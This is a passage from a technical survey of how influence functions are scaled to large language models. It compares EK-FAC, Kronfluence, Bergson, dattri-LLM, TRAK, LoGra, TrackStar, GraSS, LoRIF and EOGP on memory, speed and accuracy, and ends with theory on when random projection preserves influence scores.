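Grosse and colleagues used four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens in total. Ruis and colleagues used two models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and 5 million documents spread over the whole of pretraining. Their curvature estimates involved more than 300 billion numbers, or 1.2 terabytes at 4 bytes each, but they identify the document gradients as the bottleneck. To check their code, they compared its scores with those from a public EK-FAC implementation and found a correlation above 0.99.

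Ruis and colleagues, like Grosse and colleagues, covered only the MLP layers. They point out that some forms of reasoning happen in the attention heads, so leaving those out could matter for their mathematical questions. Both teams also left out fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues took the query gradients from models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the curvature and document gradients from the base models. This amounts to assuming that the curvature of the fine-tuning stage is the identity matrix.

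For small models, a search can cover the whole corpus. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* scored all 2.44 million sentences of a Wikipedia corpus for five language models with 67 million parameters each. Fitting and scoring took 190 GPU-hours on L40S chips, while the retraining runs that tested the results took about 5,700 hours on H100s.

The 190 hours are more than the number of passes would suggest. They come to 38 hours per model, while training one of these models for 40 epochs took about 23 hours, though on a faster chip. The type of score probably explains much of the difference. The team divided each influence by $\sqrt{g^\top B g}$, where $g$ is the training gradient and $B$ is the EK-FAC inverse, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. This requires rotating every training gradient into the eigenvector basis, whereas an ordinary search rotates only the query gradients.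 For one of this model's 768 × 768 weight matrices and a sentence of 30 tokens, the rotation takes about 17 times as many multiplications as the pass itself.

Liu and colleagues have since run EK-FAC on Qwen1.5-110B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in the 2023 study. They included the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, but not the embeddings or the output layer. But this was a speed test that used compressed factors, with 512 training sequences and four queries on four H200 GPUs. At the measured speed of 5.6 sequences per second, 5 million documents would take about ten days on the same machine.

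### Why the curvature needs several GPUs

The table shows how much memory EK-FAC's eigenvectors and eigenvalues take up for the MLP layers of the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Model size | Model weights at 2 bytes | MLP eigenvectors and eigenvalues at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 15 GB | 148 GB |
| 14B | 30 GB | 166 GB |
| 32B | 65 GB | 716 GB |
| 72B | 145 GB | 1.1 TB |
| 110B | 222 GB | 2.8 TB |

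The 7-billion-parameter model's curvature does not fit in the 141 gigabytes of memory on one H200 GPU. The 14-billion-parameter model's curvature takes only slightly more memory because its MLP layers are narrower than the smaller model's.

These sizes match the limits that Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found in *Bergson* on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, which have at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Their software handled a model with 72 billion parameters when computing plain gradient dot products, but only 14 billion with EK-FAC.

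The usual solution is to shard large matrices, that is, to split them among several GPUs. PyTorch's fully sharded data parallel mode (FSDP) does this for the model's weights, while its older distributed mode keeps a full copy of them on each GPU. Quirke and colleagues also shard the EK-FAC matrices, which leaves more GPU memory for larger batches.

Once the curvature is fitted, groups of GPUs can run the search without communicating with each other. Each group can keep its own sharded copy of the model and process its own part of the corpus. Quirke and colleagues tested this arrangement for collecting gradients from a 12-billion-parameter model, using two machines with eight A100s each.

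Lower precision also saves memory, but its effect on accuracy has not been established. Quirke and colleagues say the effect of collecting gradients at reduced precision is not well characterized. Liu and colleagues ran their largest speed tests in a 16-bit format and their accuracy tests in 32-bit arithmetic, so the accuracy results do not apply directly to the fastest settings.

### Kronfluence, Bergson and dattri-LLM

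Kronfluence is a PyTorch package that computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores. It supports sharding, per-token scores, and the kind of low-rank compression used in query batching. It does not store training gradients, so each new batch of queries requires another pass over the corpus.

Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, can either save the training gradients to disk and reuse them for later queries, or stream through the corpus and save only the scores. Streaming uses little storage and doesn't require compressing the training gradients, so it suits a fixed set of queries and a large corpus. Saving the gradients is more useful when new queries keep arriving.

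Liu and colleagues designed dattri-LLM to reduce the arithmetic. A layer's gradient can be stored as a full matrix or as the inputs $a_t$ and output gradients $b_t$ used to build it. Both forms give exactly the same dot product but require different numbers of operations. For one of the MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-7B and sequences of 512 tokens, comparing one query gradient with one training gradient takes about 12 times fewer operations in the separate form, because it avoids building two full matrices. With 80 queries and a large training set, the full form takes about 12 times fewer, because each matrix is built once and used many times. The software estimates the number of operations for both forms in each layer and uses the form that needs fewer.

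The most direct comparison of the three programs is a small one by Liu and colleagues. They used each program to score 1,024 training sequences for Pythia-410M on a single A40 GPU, with the same batch size and uncompressed EK-FAC.

| Software | Time, 1 query | Time, 16 queries | GPU memory, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 223 s | 230 s | 38 GB |
| Bergson | 278 s | 461 s | 44 GB |
| Kronfluence | 347 s | 360 s | 28 GB |

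dattri-LLM, the testers' own program, was the fastest, but Kronfluence used the least memory. The gaps were far wider in the larger tests on four H200s. On Qwen2.5-7B, dattri-LLM processed 84 sequences per second and Bergson 0.5, while Kronfluence ran out of memory on models larger than 3 billion parameters. Those tests favor dattri-LLM because it compressed the factors to 64 dimensions on each side, while Bergson and Kronfluence used full-size factors. They also favor it because they covered only 512 sequences, so the work of fitting the curvature was spread over few sequences.

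At 0.5 sequences per second, Bergson took about 17 minutes to finish the whole job. It processed 40 sequences per second when it computed plain gradient dot products, so nearly all of the 17 minutes must have gone into computing the curvature. At 40 sequences per second, computing the gradients for a search of 5 million documents would take about 35 hours, and the eigenvector calculations would add little to that.

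The memory limits also depend on the setup. Quirke and colleagues ran Kronfluence on a model with 14 billion parameters, more than four times the limit in tests by Liu and colleagues. Quirke's team had more GPU memory, and Liu's team also capped RAM at 256 gigabytes.

Liu and colleagues also checked accuracy by retraining a model 50 times, each time leaving out one training sequence, and correlating the scores with the changes in loss on 64 queries. With uncompressed EK-FAC and the same damping rule, dattri-LLM and Bergson had nearly identical rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 on GPT-2, and both had 0.43 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but dattri-LLM was about ten times faster on each model.

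Compression made the 110-billion-parameter run possible, though it changed the results. On OLMo-3-7B, compressing the factors to 64 dimensions cut the time for 64 queries from 57 minutes to 2 minutes but lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30. On GPT-2, it raised the correlation from 0.66 to 0.70.

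## Can gradients be compressed before the curvature is inverted?

An EK-FAC search recomputes every training gradient for each new batch of queries. Several groups instead compress each training gradient, save the compressed version, and reuse it for every later query. The curvature matrix for the compressed gradients is also small, so a GPU can invert it directly.

The compression multiplies each gradient by a matrix $P$ that has one column per parameter but only $k$ rows, with $k$ typically in the thousands. The result, $Pg$, is the projected gradient, a list of $k$ numbers. The score becomes

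$$(Pq)^\top\,(PHP^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(Pg).$$

With $k = 4{,}096$, the matrix to invert has 17 million entries. A new query then takes one backward pass, one multiplication by the saved inverse, and a scan of the saved gradients. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out that this turns attribution into a search for similar vectors, for which fast software already exists.

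Compressing gradients before inverting the curvature can change the influence score a lot. In the earlier two-parameter example, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and damping of 0.1, let $P$ be the single row $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The query and training gradients are both $(1,1)$, which lies along this row, so the projection preserves them. But the projected curvature is the average of the two eigenvalues, 5.05, and the score falls from 5.1 to 2/5.15, or about 0.39. The score falls because the formula describes a model whose parameters can move only along the rows of $P$, and every move along this row changes the high-curvature parameter.

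### TRAK and the size of a random projection

Park and colleagues began this line of work for large neural networks in 2023 with TRAK, which fills $P$ with random Gaussian numbers. The recipe is short:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient of the margin, the log-odds that the model gives the correct label.
2. Multiply this gradient by $P$ and save the result as one row of a table $\Phi$.
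3. Compute the $k \times k$ matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ and invert it.
4. Project the query's gradient in the same way, multiply it by the inverse, and take its dot product with every row of $\Phi$.
5. Multiply each score by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This converts the margin gradient into a loss gradient, up to sign.

$\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a sum of outer products of gradients, so it takes the place of the curvature matrix. It gives every example the same weight, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ of a two-label classifier weights each example by $p(1-p)$.

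Park and colleagues tried TRAK on image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and the image-text model CLIP. For models with billions of parameters, the projection becomes the obstacle. With 8 billion parameters and $k = 4{,}096$, $P$ would take about 128 terabytes. TRAK uses special GPU code to avoid storing $P$, but it still needs the full gradient of each example, which is 32 gigabytes. Multiplying this gradient by $P$ takes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations per example, more than twice as many as running a 512-token sequence forward and backward through the model. Choe and colleagues found that both TRAK and the Arnoldi method ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

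### LoGra: two small projections per layer

Choe and colleagues avoid both the huge matrix and the full gradient with LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection. As before, a linear layer's gradient is the sum $\sum_t b_t a_t^\top$ over tokens. LoGra shrinks the inputs $a_t$ and the output gradients $b_t$ first, using one small matrix for each:

$$\tilde D = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}}\, b_t)(P_{\text{in}}\, a_t)^\top.$$

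Suppose $a = (1,2,0)$ and $b = (3,-1)$, and let $P_{\text{in}} = (1,1,1)$ and $P_{\text{out}} = (1,-1)$. Projecting $a$ and $b$ gives 3 and 4, whose product is 12. Building the six-entry gradient matrix first and then projecting it also gives 12. LoGra projects the vectors first, so it never builds the large matrix.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, projecting each side to 64 numbers reduces the gradient from 67 million entries to 4,096. Per token, the two projections take about 2% as many multiplications as the layer's forward pass. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes.

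The implementation adds a side branch to each linear layer. The branch multiplies the input by $P_{\text{in}}$, then by a small matrix $B$, then by $P_{\text{out}}^\top$. $B$ is zero, so the branch does not change the model's output. But the gradient of the loss with respect to $B$ is $\tilde D$, so standard automatic differentiation software can compute the projected gradient.

Choe and colleagues tried random projections and projections onto the top K-FAC eigenvectors, which they call PCA initialization. Their argument for the eigenvectors qualifies the earlier two-parameter example. The inverse amplifies flat directions, but training gradients also have smaller components along them. As with EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues, the average squared component along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. If the query gradient follows the same pattern, a direction's typical contribution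 to the score is proportional to

$$\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda}.$$

With eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and damping of 0.1, these weights are 0.99 and 0.5. The gradient $(1,1)$ in the example was therefore unusually large along the flat direction. A direction matters little only if its eigenvalue is well below the damping, and even then many such directions may matter together. This agrees with Wang and colleagues, who found that flat directions mattered at a damping of 0.0001.

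In tests against retrained models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and noticeably more accurate than TRAK, gradient dot products and comparisons of the model's internal representations. The tests covered a small network on FashionMNIST, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, where the team did not run TRAK. PCA initialization beat random projection on the two image tasks but did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their K-FAC code handled weight sharing across tokens badly, and they used random projections for larger language models.

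The speed test used the 8-billion-parameter Llama3-8B-Instruct, one A100 GPU and a billion tokens of web text.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Query-example pairs scored per second, 4 queries at a time | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Query-example pairs scored per second, 256 queries at a time | – | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 GB | 14–15 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |

Choe and colleagues report that LoGra is 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC, but this figure compares LoGra running 256 queries at a time with EK-FAC running 4, and it leaves out the time LoGra needs to build its store. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries. At the measured speeds, LoGra would take about 59 hours to build the store and less than 2 hours to scan it, making it about 185 times faster overall.

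The EK-FAC run also did not use the low-rank query compression of Grosse and colleagues. That compression would let all 256 queries fit in memory together, so EK-FAC would scan the corpus once instead of 64 times, taking about 180 hours plus some extra time for scoring. LoGra would then be about three times faster for the first 256 queries. Its gain would be larger for the next 256, which would take LoGra another 2 hours and EK-FAC another 180.

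Disk space limited the experiment to a billion tokens. The stored gradients take up 3.5 kilobytes per token, several hundred times as much as the text. Choe and colleagues put the price of storage at about 3 cents per terabyte per hour, so keeping the gradients costs about \$2.50 a day. They put the price of an A100 at about \$4 an hour.

### TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied a similar projection to all 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, that they had used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. They needed neither a word filter nor a sample. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps:

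1. Divide each entry by the square root of its average squared value, which the optimizer has already estimated during training. This is a curvature correction that treats every parameter separately, and it happens before the projection can mix parameters together.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers with a two-sided random projection like LoGra's.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, where $R$ is an average outer product of projected gradients. Since this happens to both the query and the training gradient, their dot product contains $R^{-1}$.
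4. Scale the vector to length 1.

TrackStar differs most from earlier methods in its matrix $R$. The queries were factual prompts built from templates, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". When the curvature matrix was estimated from training text alone, the top results often resembled the template but had little to do with the fact. Chang and colleagues therefore blended in a second matrix estimated from the query gradients, giving it 90% of the weight in one experiment and 99% in another. The inverse then shrinks gradients along about a thousand directions that the queries share.

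The table reports two metrics for 5,415 facts and a search over 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first retrieved sentence that states the fact. The tail-patch score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer after one extra training step on a retrieved example, averaged over the top ten examples.

| Version | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
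|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| With unit length | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| With unit length and optimizer correction | 0.300 | +0.71% |
| With unit length and $R$ from training text | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| With all three | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| TrackStar, with the blended $R$ | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Scaling gradients to unit length helped more than any curvature correction. Without it, long and irrelevant passages rank high because their gradients are large. The optimizer correction and $R$ are largely interchangeable, as expected, since both estimate the same curvature. On the full pretraining corpus, scaling to unit length raised the tail-patch score from 0.04% to 1.95%, and adding the blended $R$ raised it to 2.11%.

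TRAK did far worse in this search over millions of candidates than in its own tests. When Chang and colleagues repeated a smaller setup with about 300 candidate sentences per fact, TRAK reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401. They attribute its failure at the larger scale mainly to the margin gradient and the missing normalization.

Unit-length scores measure something different from the original influence function, because they discard how strongly an example pushes on the model. The tail-patch test also measures the effect of adding an example to a finished model rather than removing it before training. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, was still more reliable than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on its results raised the answer's probability by less than half as much as training on TrackStar's.

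The saved gradients fill 87 terabytes, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte per passage. Chang and colleagues stopped at 65,536 numbers per gradient because of memory limits, although results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as they kept more numbers.

### GraSS: skipping most of the entries

Projecting takes time even with two small matrices, so some methods discard most of the values they would otherwise project. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) keeps a random subset of gradient entries and does no projection. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025), in *GraSS*, combine a subset with a projection. Their version for linear layers, FactGraSS, keeps some entries of the layer's input and output gradient, builds a small gradient matrix from them, and compresses it with a sparse random projection, which takes few operations because most of its entries are zero. They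 report throughput up to 165% higher than the best earlier methods on models with billions of parameters.

FactGraSS speeds up building the store but does not make it smaller than a LoGra store with the same number of values. *LoRIF* reports that, on GPT-2, FactGraSS has less than half of LoRIF's linear datamodeling score (LDS) when both use the same disk space. Combining the two by adding a mask to LoRIF made the projection steps 1.39 times faster with almost no loss of LDS in a medium-sized store, but in a small store it lowered the LDS from 0.139 to 0.126 or 0.114, depending on the mask.

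### LoRIF: storing each projected gradient as thin factors

When the gradient store is large, most of the query time goes to reading it from disk. On GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences and 1,000 queries, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. LoRIF, published in January 2026, shrinks both the store and the curvature matrix.

LoGra's projected gradient for one layer is a small matrix, and LoRIF approximates it by $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are thin matrices with $c$ columns each. One GPT-2 layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Dividing both dimensions by 4 gives a projected gradient with 192 × 768 = 147,456 entries. With $c = 1$, LoRIF stores 192 + 768 = 960 numbers instead. This approximation is crude, capturing only 30–38% of the squared size of the projected gradient on GPT-2.

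The curvature matrix for that layer would have 147,456 rows and take up 87 gigabytes, so LoRIF does not build it. Let $\Phi$ be the table of projected gradients for the layer, with one row per training example. A truncated singular value decomposition of $\Phi$ finds the $r$ steepest directions of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which are the columns of a matrix $V$, and their eigenvalues $\sigma_i^2$. The Woodbury identity, which the Nyström method also uses, then gives

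$$\big(V\Sigma^2V^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac1\lambda I \;-\; V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\lambda(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)}\right)V^\top.$$

Along a direction in $V$, this equals $1/(\sigma_i^2+\lambda)$, the correct damped inverse. Along every other direction it equals $1/\lambda$, as in the Nyström method, so LoRIF overestimates the contribution of those directions, whereas Arnoldi iteration drops them. LoRIF limits the error by setting the damping to a tenth of the average of the top eigenvalues, which is larger than a tenth of the average of all the eigenvalues.

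The tests on GPT-2 used five models trained from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the training set. A GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes.

| Method | Store | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB (curvature only) | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| Gradient dot product | 575 GiB | 210 s | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 575 GiB | 241 s | 0.262 |
| LoGra, large | 575 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, $c = 32$ | 511 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
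| LoGra, medium | 144 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, $c = 1$ | 17 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoGra, small | 36 GiB | 16 s | 0.137 |
| LoRIF, $c = 1$, smaller projection | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | 0.139 |

At equal accuracy, LoRIF needs about a ninth of LoGra's disk space. It is also faster than LoGra, except in the most accurate setting, where it was slower. The compression loses accuracy relative to EK-FAC. Keeping the large projection but skipping the thin factors raised the LDS to 0.388, close to EK-FAC, but the store grew to 2,300 GiB for a corpus with about half a gigabyte of text.

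EK-FAC probably needs less time than the 20 hours it took. LoGra's full pass over the same corpus took about 15 minutes, so the EK-FAC run must have repeated that pass for many small batches of queries, or spent most of its time on something other than gradients. TrackStar's LDS is probably lower because TrackStar scales gradients to unit length. The LDS adds up scores over half the training set, and that sum depends on how large each gradient was.

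For larger models, the team used the tail-patch score, taking one training step on a whole batch of retrieved examples instead of one step per example.

| Model and method | Store | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
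| Apertus-70B, LoRIF, large | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

The gradient stores covered 2.2 million fine-tuning examples for OLMo and 3.8 million for Apertus. Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, is the largest model in a published test of a reusable gradient store. A direct leave-one-out check on GPT-2 used 1,024 training sequences, 50 deletions and 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

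### EOGP: one bit per coordinate

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026) introduces EOGP, which applies the curvature before compressing the gradients. The inverse can be split evenly between the query gradient and the training gradient by half-whitening each one, which means dividing its component along each eigenvector by $\sqrt{\lambda_j+\lambda}$. The influence score is then the dot product of the two half-whitened gradients.

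The paper then considers how to reduce each half-whitened gradient to $k$ numbers without knowing the future queries. It proves that, among linear maps, principal component analysis (PCA) gives the smallest worst-case error over queries of a fixed size, averaged over training examples. PCA keeps the $k$ directions with the largest average squared components. Because the error is averaged, a training example unlike all the others may still lose most of its gradient.

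PCA on billions of coordinates is impossible, so EOGP approximates it in each layer:

1. Fit EK-FAC and keep the eigenvectors with the largest corrected eigenvalues, 262,144 of them for the language models.
2. Compute the half-whitened component of each training gradient along these eigenvectors.
3. Reduce these components to a smaller number, such as 2,048, with a PCA matrix fitted on 10,000 training conversations.
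4. Save only the sign of each coordinate, plus one number for the layer, the average absolute value of its coordinates.

Coordinates of 3, −1 and 2 become the signs +, − and + and the scale 2, which represent 2, −2 and 2. If the query's coordinates are 1, 0 and 1, the score is 4 instead of 5. The query keeps its full precision because it does not need to be stored.

The PCA step partly corrects an error in EK-FAC. In the earlier layer with two inputs and two outputs, two weights always had the same gradient, but EK-FAC assigned a curvature of 4 to both their sum and their difference. PCA drops the difference because it never varies. However, it does not correct the sum, which half-whitening has already scaled using EK-FAC's curvature of 4 instead of the true value of 8.

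On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 kilobytes per example had a higher LDS than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF did with 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, whose gradients take up 162 megabytes each.

Retraining the OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, required too much compute, so the team measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC scores instead. Using 100 queries and 1,000 candidate training examples, they compared the overall rankings and the overlap between each method's top 20 examples and EK-FAC's, giving more weight to higher positions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC better than the other compressed methods did at every matched amount of storage. It also beat a version without the PCA step. With the same number of coordinates, one-bit and 16-bit storage gave similar agreement, so saving more coordinates at lower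 precision was a better use of a fixed amount of disk space.

Scoring methods by their agreement with EK-FAC favors those built on EK-FAC over LoGra, which estimates its own curvature after projecting. The team tested this by giving LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC half-whitening, and both remained well behind EOGP. Both also generally did worse than their original versions, so the right way to treat the curvature depends on the projection. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use a different order, compressing the gradients first and then fitting K-FAC to them.

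Across 28 GPT-2 configurations, the rank correlation between a method's top-20 agreement with EK-FAC and its LDS was 0.95, which supports using EK-FAC agreement as a stand-in for retraining. But GPT-2 is one small model, and choosing 20 examples from 1,000 is much easier than choosing them from millions, as TRAK's collapse suggests.

One-bit storage also depends on the half-whitening. On GPT-2, the correlation between EOGP's one-bit and 16-bit scores was about 0.9. For LoGra with random projections, it was 0.09 at 96 kilobytes per example. The team suggests that half-whitening makes the coordinates more similar in size, so replacing their sizes with one average introduces less error.

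### What a store costs to keep, read and build

The timing tests on the OLMo 2 models used comparable settings for LoGra and EOGP. For each training example, LoGra saved 2,025 values per layer at 2 bytes each, or 4,050 bytes. EOGP saved 2,048 signs in 256 bytes and a 2-byte scale, or 258 bytes. For 10 million training examples and 100 layers, LoGra would need about 4 terabytes of storage and EOGP about 0.26 terabytes.

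EOGP must also store its PCA matrices, which take about 1.07 gigabytes per layer and add 0.11 terabytes here. Their size does not grow with the corpus, so for a small corpus they can take more space than the compression saves. The 32-billion-parameter model's 448 matrices take 481 gigabytes, as much as the compressed gradients of about 4 million examples.

In the GPT-2 test of LoRIF, the disk read data at about 3 gigabytes per second. At that rate, reading the LoGra store in this example would take 22 minutes and reading the EOGP store about a minute and a half. The reading time hardly depends on the number of queries, so a user who collects queries and runs them together has to read the store only once.

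Compression does not shorten the first pass over the corpus by much, because each method still runs the model forward and backward on every example. On one B200 GPU, EOGP took 0.10 seconds per example for OLMo 2 7B and LoGra took 0.13, so 10 million examples would take 12 and 15 days. Building LoRIF's store for Apertus-70B took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 GPUs. Further training changes the gradients, so the developer then has to rebuild the store.

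### Comparing the methods

| Method | Saved for each training example | Source of the curvature | Largest test | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | $k$ values from one random projection | Outer products of projected gradients | Image classifiers, BERT, mT5, CLIP | LDS |
| LoGra | A small matrix per layer | Outer products of projected gradients | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | LDS, and the effect of removing top examples |
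| TrackStar | 65,536 values, scaled to unit length | Optimizer statistics, then outer products from training text and queries | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Mean reciprocal rank, tail-patch score |
| GraSS | A short vector per layer from selected entries | Outer products of compressed gradients | Billions of parameters | LDS, in the LoRIF comparison |
| LoRIF | Two thin matrices per layer | Steepest directions of the projected gradients | 70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples | LDS on GPT-2, tail-patch score on larger models |
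| EOGP | One bit per coordinate and one scale per layer | EK-FAC | 32 billion parameters, 1,000 candidates | LDS on GPT-2, agreement with EK-FAC on larger models |

The accuracy figures are comparable only within a single paper. LoRIF and EOGP both report LDS on GPT-2, but LoRIF trained its models from scratch on 233,000 sequences, while EOGP fine-tuned the public GPT-2 weights on the much smaller WikiText-2. The tail-patch scores for TrackStar and LoRIF come from different training steps, and the LoRIF team chose its learning rates by hand. In most of the direct comparisons, the team that proposed the winning method also ran the competing methods, using either its competitors' code or its own version of it.

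## When does random projection preserve influence scores?

The usual reason for trusting scores from projected gradients, such as those of TRAK and LoGra, is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. If $k$ is at least a constant times $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, a random projection of any $n$ vectors to $k$ dimensions will very probably preserve the distance between every pair to within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. For a million gradients and an error of 10%, $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ is about 1,400, however many parameters the model has.

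The lemma also limits the error in dot products, so it justifies ranking training examples by projected gradient dot products. But an influence score has an inverse matrix between the two gradients, and the projection changes the matrix being inverted. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that preserving distances does not control the effect of the inversion, and they work out what is needed to control it.

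### Ten thousand perpendicular gradients

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples whose gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let the curvature matrix $H$ be the empirical Fisher, the average of the gradients' outer products. $H$ has 10,000 eigenvalues of 1/10,000, so without damping each example's influence on itself is 10,000.

Randomly projecting each gradient to $k = 1{,}000$ numbers typically changes the squared lengths of the gradients, and the squared distances between them, by about 4.5%, as expected from the lemma. But the projected self-influences average exactly 1,000, a tenth of the correct value. If $\Phi$ is the table of projected gradients, with one row per example, then the self-influence of example $i$ is 10,000 times the $i$th diagonal entry of $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$. This matrix projects onto a 1,000-dimensional space, so its diagonal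 entries sum to 1,000 and average 0.1.

The lemma covers the 10,000 gradients and the differences between pairs of them, but the inverse also depends on weighted combinations of thousands of gradients. These combinations span a 10,000-dimensional space, and $P$ maps a 9,000-dimensional subspace of it to zero.

*Influence Sketching* (2016), which used random projection to find influential data points in large regressions, relied instead on the argument that a random projection approximately preserves the column space of the data table (every prediction that a linear model could make on it) so long as $k$ is "sufficiently large". For undamped influence, preserving the column space is closer to the right condition.

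### Without damping, the projection must keep every direction

Let $r$ be the rank of $H$, the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. Hu and colleagues prove that the undamped projected score equals the true one for all gradients in the span of these directions if and only if $P$ maps no nonzero vector in that span to zero, which requires $k \ge r$. A random Gaussian matrix with at least $r$ rows meets this condition with probability 1.

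The proof has two cases. If $P$ loses no information about the gradients, the $P$ inside the inverse cancels the $P$ applied to each gradient. If $P$ sends some nonzero gradient $g$ to zero, the projected self-influence of $g$ is 0 but its true self-influence is positive. The relative error is then 100%, so no guarantee of the form "within 10% for every gradient" can hold.

The result also shows that, without damping, a projection doesn't need to preserve distances to preserve influence scores. In the two-parameter example, any invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $P$ gives exactly the right score, even if it stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000.

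In a network with more parameters than training examples, the per-example gradients are usually linearly independent, so $r$ is about $n$. With a million examples, a projection that preserves undamped influence scores exactly would then need about a million numbers per gradient.

### With damping, the effective dimension takes over

Damping swamps tiny eigenvalues, and the effective dimension counts the directions that still matter:

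$$d_\lambda(H) = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda}.$$

An eigenvalue far above the damping adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below it adds almost 0. For a matrix with four eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | Contribution at λ = 0.1 | Contribution at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Effective dimension | 2.49 | 1.51 |

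The rank is 4 in both columns. Hu and colleagues prove that if

$$k \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times\frac{d_\lambda(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair of gradients $g$ and $q$ in the span of the training gradients satisfies

$$|\text{projected score} - \text{true score}| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{g^\top H^{\dagger} g}\,\sqrt{q^\top H^{\dagger} q},$$

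where $H^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse.

The proof rewrites both scores so that they differ only in one matrix, which is $H$ in the true score and a randomly perturbed version $\hat H$ in the projected score. It then shows that $\hat H + \lambda I$ stays within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon/2$ of $H + \lambda I$ in every direction. This is much easier than approximating $H$ itself to the same relative accuracy. If projection triples an eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.003, for example, adding damping of 0.1 gives 0.101 and 0.103, which differ by only 2%. An older argument based on standard random projection results requires relative accuracy in every eigenvalue of $H$, so $k$ must grow with the rank.

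The guarantee is weakest for gradients with large components along very flat directions, because its right-hand side contains the undamped self-influences of $g$ and $q$. In the two-parameter example, with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, damping of 0.1 and both gradients equal to $(1,1)$, each self-influence is 10.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the permitted error is about 1.0, or 20% of the true score of 5.1. If the flat eigenvalue were 0.001, the permitted error would be 100 and the true score only 10.

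Hu and colleagues also show that the dependence on $d_\lambda$ cannot be improved in general. They construct a matrix with many eigenvalues equal to $\lambda$ and the rest close to zero. For this matrix, if a Gaussian projection has far fewer than $d_\lambda/\varepsilon^2$ rows, then with probability at least 1/32 some gradient has an error of order $\varepsilon$. Other matrices may need fewer rows.

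### What a projection that is too small does

A projection that is too small acts like extra damping. LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, prove that inverting a randomly projected matrix with damping $\lambda$ has, to first order, the same effect as inverting the original matrix with a larger damping $\mu$, where

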